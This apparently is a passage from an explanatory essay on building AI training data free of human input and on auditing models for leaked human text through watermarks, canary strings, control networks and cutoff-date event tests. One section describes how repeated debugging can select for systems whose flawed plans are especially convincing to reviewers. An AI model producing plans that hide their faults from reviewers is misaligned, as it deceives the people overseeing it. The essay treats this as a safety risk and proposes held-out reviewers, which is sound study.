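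| A generator with 10,000 characters of code | 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) |
| The 2,664 treebank rules of Veitsman and colleagues, at 40 bits each | 107,000 bits (13 kilobytes) |
| A billion tokens of model-written text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 billion bits (2.1 gigabytes) |

These are upper limits, and the last one is far too high as an estimate, because much of any text is predictable and part of the rest comes from random sampling. Even if only 20 bits in every 1,000 tokens give the student new information about people, a billion tokens carry 20 million bits of it, more than a million times as much as the choice among 4,096 settings.

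### Why a few bits can still matter

How much human input matters depends on why someone is avoiding it, not just on how many bits it contains. Someone who avoids human data for safety may not mind 13 kilobytes of treebank grammar rules much, because the rules cannot teach a network what people approve of. But the same rules would ruin an experiment on whether a network develops English-like grammar without English.

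Kumar and Garrabrant describe two ways in which a little information can matter for safety. The first, which they call "implicit human models", is that even a task that seems unrelated to people reveals something about why people set it. In their example of the mass transit system, nobody can specify the task without describing passengers. A capable AI system could infer the size of human bodies from the width of the seats, and the hours of the working day from the timing of the busiest trains. Abstract puzzles reveal less, but they still contain some information about whoever designed them, especially if the designer chose them because they resemble problems people have.

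The second source of human input is repeated debugging. Engineers may test a system, notice a strange plan, reject it and change the system. After many rounds, they have selected for systems whose plans pass their inspection, and a plan can pass because it is good or because its faults are hard to see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" because the selection happens outside the training run. It can occur even if no version of the system was trained on human data.

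The 12 bits described earlier are enough to cause a problem here, because choosing among N candidates can make any property up to N times as likely. Suppose one version in 4,096 produces bad plans that reviewers find especially convincing. A developer who trains a single version will almost certainly avoid this fault. If the developer trains 4,096 versions and keeps the one reviewers like best, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault, in which case reviewers will choose it.

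Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than that inside training, where a system that models people can adapt to their approval far more often. That seems right, since a team may debug a system 50 times, while a training run can use 100,000 ratings. A developer can reduce the pressure from the outer loop further by keeping a second group of reviewers whose verdicts are never used to change the system. If the developer does revise the system after they reject it, the next version needs new reviewers.

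### A worked example: electrical circuits

Suppose a team wants to train a system on science without teaching it anything about people. The team writes a simulator that generates random circuits and calculates their currents from the laws of physics. One circuit has a 9-volt source and a 2-ohm resistor in series with a parallel pair of 3-ohm and 6-ohm resistors. The pair has a combined resistance of 2 ohms, so the total resistance is 4 ohms and the source delivers 2.25 amperes, of which 1.5 flow through the 3-ohm resistor. A language model then turns each circuit into a problem in English, and the team trains a new network on ten million of these problems, starting from random weights.

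The simulator's numbers are human-free, or nearly so. They would contain information about people only if the simulator drew its voltages from a list of common batteries and wall sockets instead of a plain range of numbers.

Most of the human material enters when a language model phrases the problems. It might write that Maya's bicycle lamp has become dim and that her father wants to know why. At 60 tokens per problem, the training set contains 600 million tokens of model-written text, from which the network can learn about names, families, bicycles and what people want from a lamp. The phrasing also requires a vocabulary for English words, and if the language model sometimes omits a resistor, the team may add a second language model to find the faulty problems. Only the checker, which just compares numbers, can stay unchanged.

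A fixed notation avoids all this. Each component becomes four numbers: its type (1 for a source, 2 for a resistor), the two points it connects, and its value. A fifth line gives the position in the list of the component whose current the network has to find:

1 1 0 9
2 1 2 2
2 2 0 3
2 2 0 6
3

The answer is 1.5. A program can write such lines directly from the simulator, with one token per digit and a few for spaces and line ends. If the simulator and this program total 5,000 characters of code, the ten million problems contain at most 40,000 bits of human information, or 5 kilobytes.

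As a middle course, the program could insert the numbers into one fixed English sentence, much as most of the programs in *ReSyn* do. Repeating one sentence ten million times adds only a few hundred bits, and a network that has never seen the words elsewhere can treat them only as a long way of writing a symbol. Almost everything the network could learn about people comes from the variety of the language model's sentences. But the notation is still shorter and easier to check than a fixed sentence.

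The notation makes the team's system less useful. The network cannot take a request in words, explain its answer or read a textbook. It can calculate the current in Maya's lamp but cannot judge whether the lamp is safe for a child, because that question cannot be written in the notation. An engineer has to turn each practical problem into numbers and decide what the result means. Kumar and Garrabrant warned of this loss of usefulness.

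The team can recover some of the convenience with a drawing program that converts diagrams into the notation by fixed rules. A language model placed in front of the network as a translator would recover more. The network's weights would stay human-free, but the product would again contain a detailed model of people. Training the network on the translator's conversations would then put human material into its weights too.

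### Looking for watermarks and markers

An auditor who has only the finished model can still test for some leaks. These tests are useful mainly for detecting text, because a selection of 12 bits leaves no detectable trace.

One method relies on watermarks, statistical patterns that some developers build into their models' output. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. Another model trained on this text picks up a little of the same preference, and researchers call such text "radioactive".

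*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to test whether a model was trained on watermarked text. The auditor feeds the text to the model and records which token it considers most likely at each position. Suppose that half of all tokens are green. Over 10,000 independent positions, a model that never trained on the text should favour a green token about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If the tested model does so 5,200 times, the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about 3 in 100,000. The auditor has to exclude positions where the model is repeating something from the text it was given. A model that never trained on the text, but whose language resembles the generator's, can also favour green tokens too often because of how the watermarked text was produced, so the test would give a false positive without a correction.

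The method can be sensitive. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detection with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried a watermark. But *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) notes that the result depends on the strength of the watermark, its share of all the training text, the size of the model and the training method. A few watermarked pages in a large pretraining corpus would be much harder to detect. The test also works only if the teacher model uses a watermark and the auditor has its key. A negative result therefore rules out very little, although a positive one is strong evidence against a claim that the pipeline is human-free.

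If the training data are available, the auditor can search them directly. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a detector for watermarked passages inside longer documents. In one test, the researchers hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document at once failed when the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, but the new detector still found the passage among 12,000. It had more difficulty when the researchers split the passage into five pieces. The detector also found 63.3% of the watermarked answers that another model wrote in five languages, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, searching a million clean documents would raise about 1,000 false alarms, each of which the auditor would have to check.

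Marker strings, called canaries, can show whether a collection of text was used in training. The developer puts a random string into every human document that is supposed to stay out, such as the test sets on its own computers. After training, the auditor compares the probability the model assigns to this string with the probabilities it assigns to 999 similar strings that nobody used. If the model never trained on the planted string, the chance that it ranks first is one in 1,000.

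*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses markers that look more like ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron and had a related model write the markers. Markers written at a low temperature resembled real emails, while a very high temperature would produce random tokens. The researchers recommend putting the markers into the final model's training run rather than a separate audit run. A developer of human-free data can safely do this with random tokens but should not do it with model-written markers, because they would add the kind of text that the audit is meant to exclude.

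Random markers can miss human text that reaches the student through a teacher. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that models memorise very unusual strings well but seldom repeat them in the text they generate. A teacher could therefore learn a marker from a human document and pass on the document's content without the marker. So the absence of a marker is some evidence that nobody trained directly on the marked files, but hardly any evidence that the training data contains no model-written text.

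### Comparing a model with a control

An auditor can also look for general signs of human text. AlphaZero developed human-like chess concepts without human games, so finding such a concept in a network is weak evidence by itself that the network trained on human data. The auditor needs a control, ideally a network of the same design that trained on verified procedural data for the same number of steps.

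Suppose an auditor gives both networks English sentences, byte by byte, and fits a linear probe to each network's activations to tell nouns from verbs. Tested on 2,000 words per network, the probe is right 74% of the time with the control and 75% with the suspect. The difference has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so it isn't evidence of a leak. If the suspect reached 85%, the auditor would have good reason to look for English in its training data. Without the control, even a score of 74% might have looked suspicious, although word length alone could explain it.

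Controls of this kind exist for models trained only on old texts. Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computing, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers it for such comparisons. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. An auditor who compares total scores would therefore confuse what a model can do with what it has read about.

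Luo and colleagues separated the two with different versions of the same test. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the style of an earlier century. On the rewritten scenes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, and that of OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The modern models were still more accurate than TypewriterLM, but the direction of the change shows which kind of text each model had learned from.

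A similar comparison could work for a supposedly human-free model. The auditor could briefly train one copy to add numbers written in ordinary digits and another to add numbers written in ten arbitrary symbols. A network that was never trained on human text, or on any other data with digits, should not learn the first task faster. If it does, the auditor should look for the source of the digits in its training. The test is uninformative for a model whose generator wrote its data in decimal numbers, such as the one in the circuit example.

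### Later facts in models of old texts

Models with a cutoff date are the best test of large-scale filtering, because any correct statement about a later event suggests a leak. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested a series of models with different cutoffs. Of their 80 predictions about major events from before their cutoffs, 76 were correct, and none of the models correctly predicted a later president or event. The high score on earlier events makes the failures on later ones stronger evidence against a leak. But such short tests cannot exclude rare leaks. Even 80 wrong answers out of 80 would be compatible with a model that can correctly answer 3.7% of questions about later events.

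Luo and colleagues built a larger test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. First, they measured how many bits per byte a model needs to encode the description of each event. For models with a cutoff, this number begins to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher afterwards, while for Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on text about all periods, it stays flat. Then they asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the information.

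The most verbose version of TypewriterLM passed the strict standard for one of the 1,168 events after 1913 (0.1%) and the relaxed standard for seven (0.6%). But it also passed the strict standard for only 6.2% of the events before 1914, and the relaxed one for 20.3%, although its corpus must describe many of them at length. A model that misses most of the events it should recall will also fail to mention most of what has leaked. If the model recalled later events as easily as earlier ones, seven passes on the relaxed standard would imply about 35 later events in the training data. The true number could be higher, since a stray mention is harder to recall than a famous battle.

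The results for talkie confirm that the test by Luo and colleagues misses some information about later events. Levine and colleagues had used an automatic classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but found that the 13-billion-parameter model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. Yet in the test, talkie met the strict standard for none of 1,025 later events and the relaxed standard for 0.9%.

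Events are also the easiest kind of leak to find. Luo and colleagues point out that their test would not detect social values from after 1913, because someone would first have to get the model to give relevant answers and then judge which period they belong to. Nearly all the leaks that matter for a human-free model are of this harder kind, because no date separates a human preference from one that arose in training.

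The event test did help the researchers find the cause. They traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes in their largest source. These volumes belonged to series that had begun before 1913, and for some series the library's catalogue gives the year of the first volume as the date. The filter had worked as intended, but the dates it used were wrong. The researchers could discover this only because they still had the training text and could search it.
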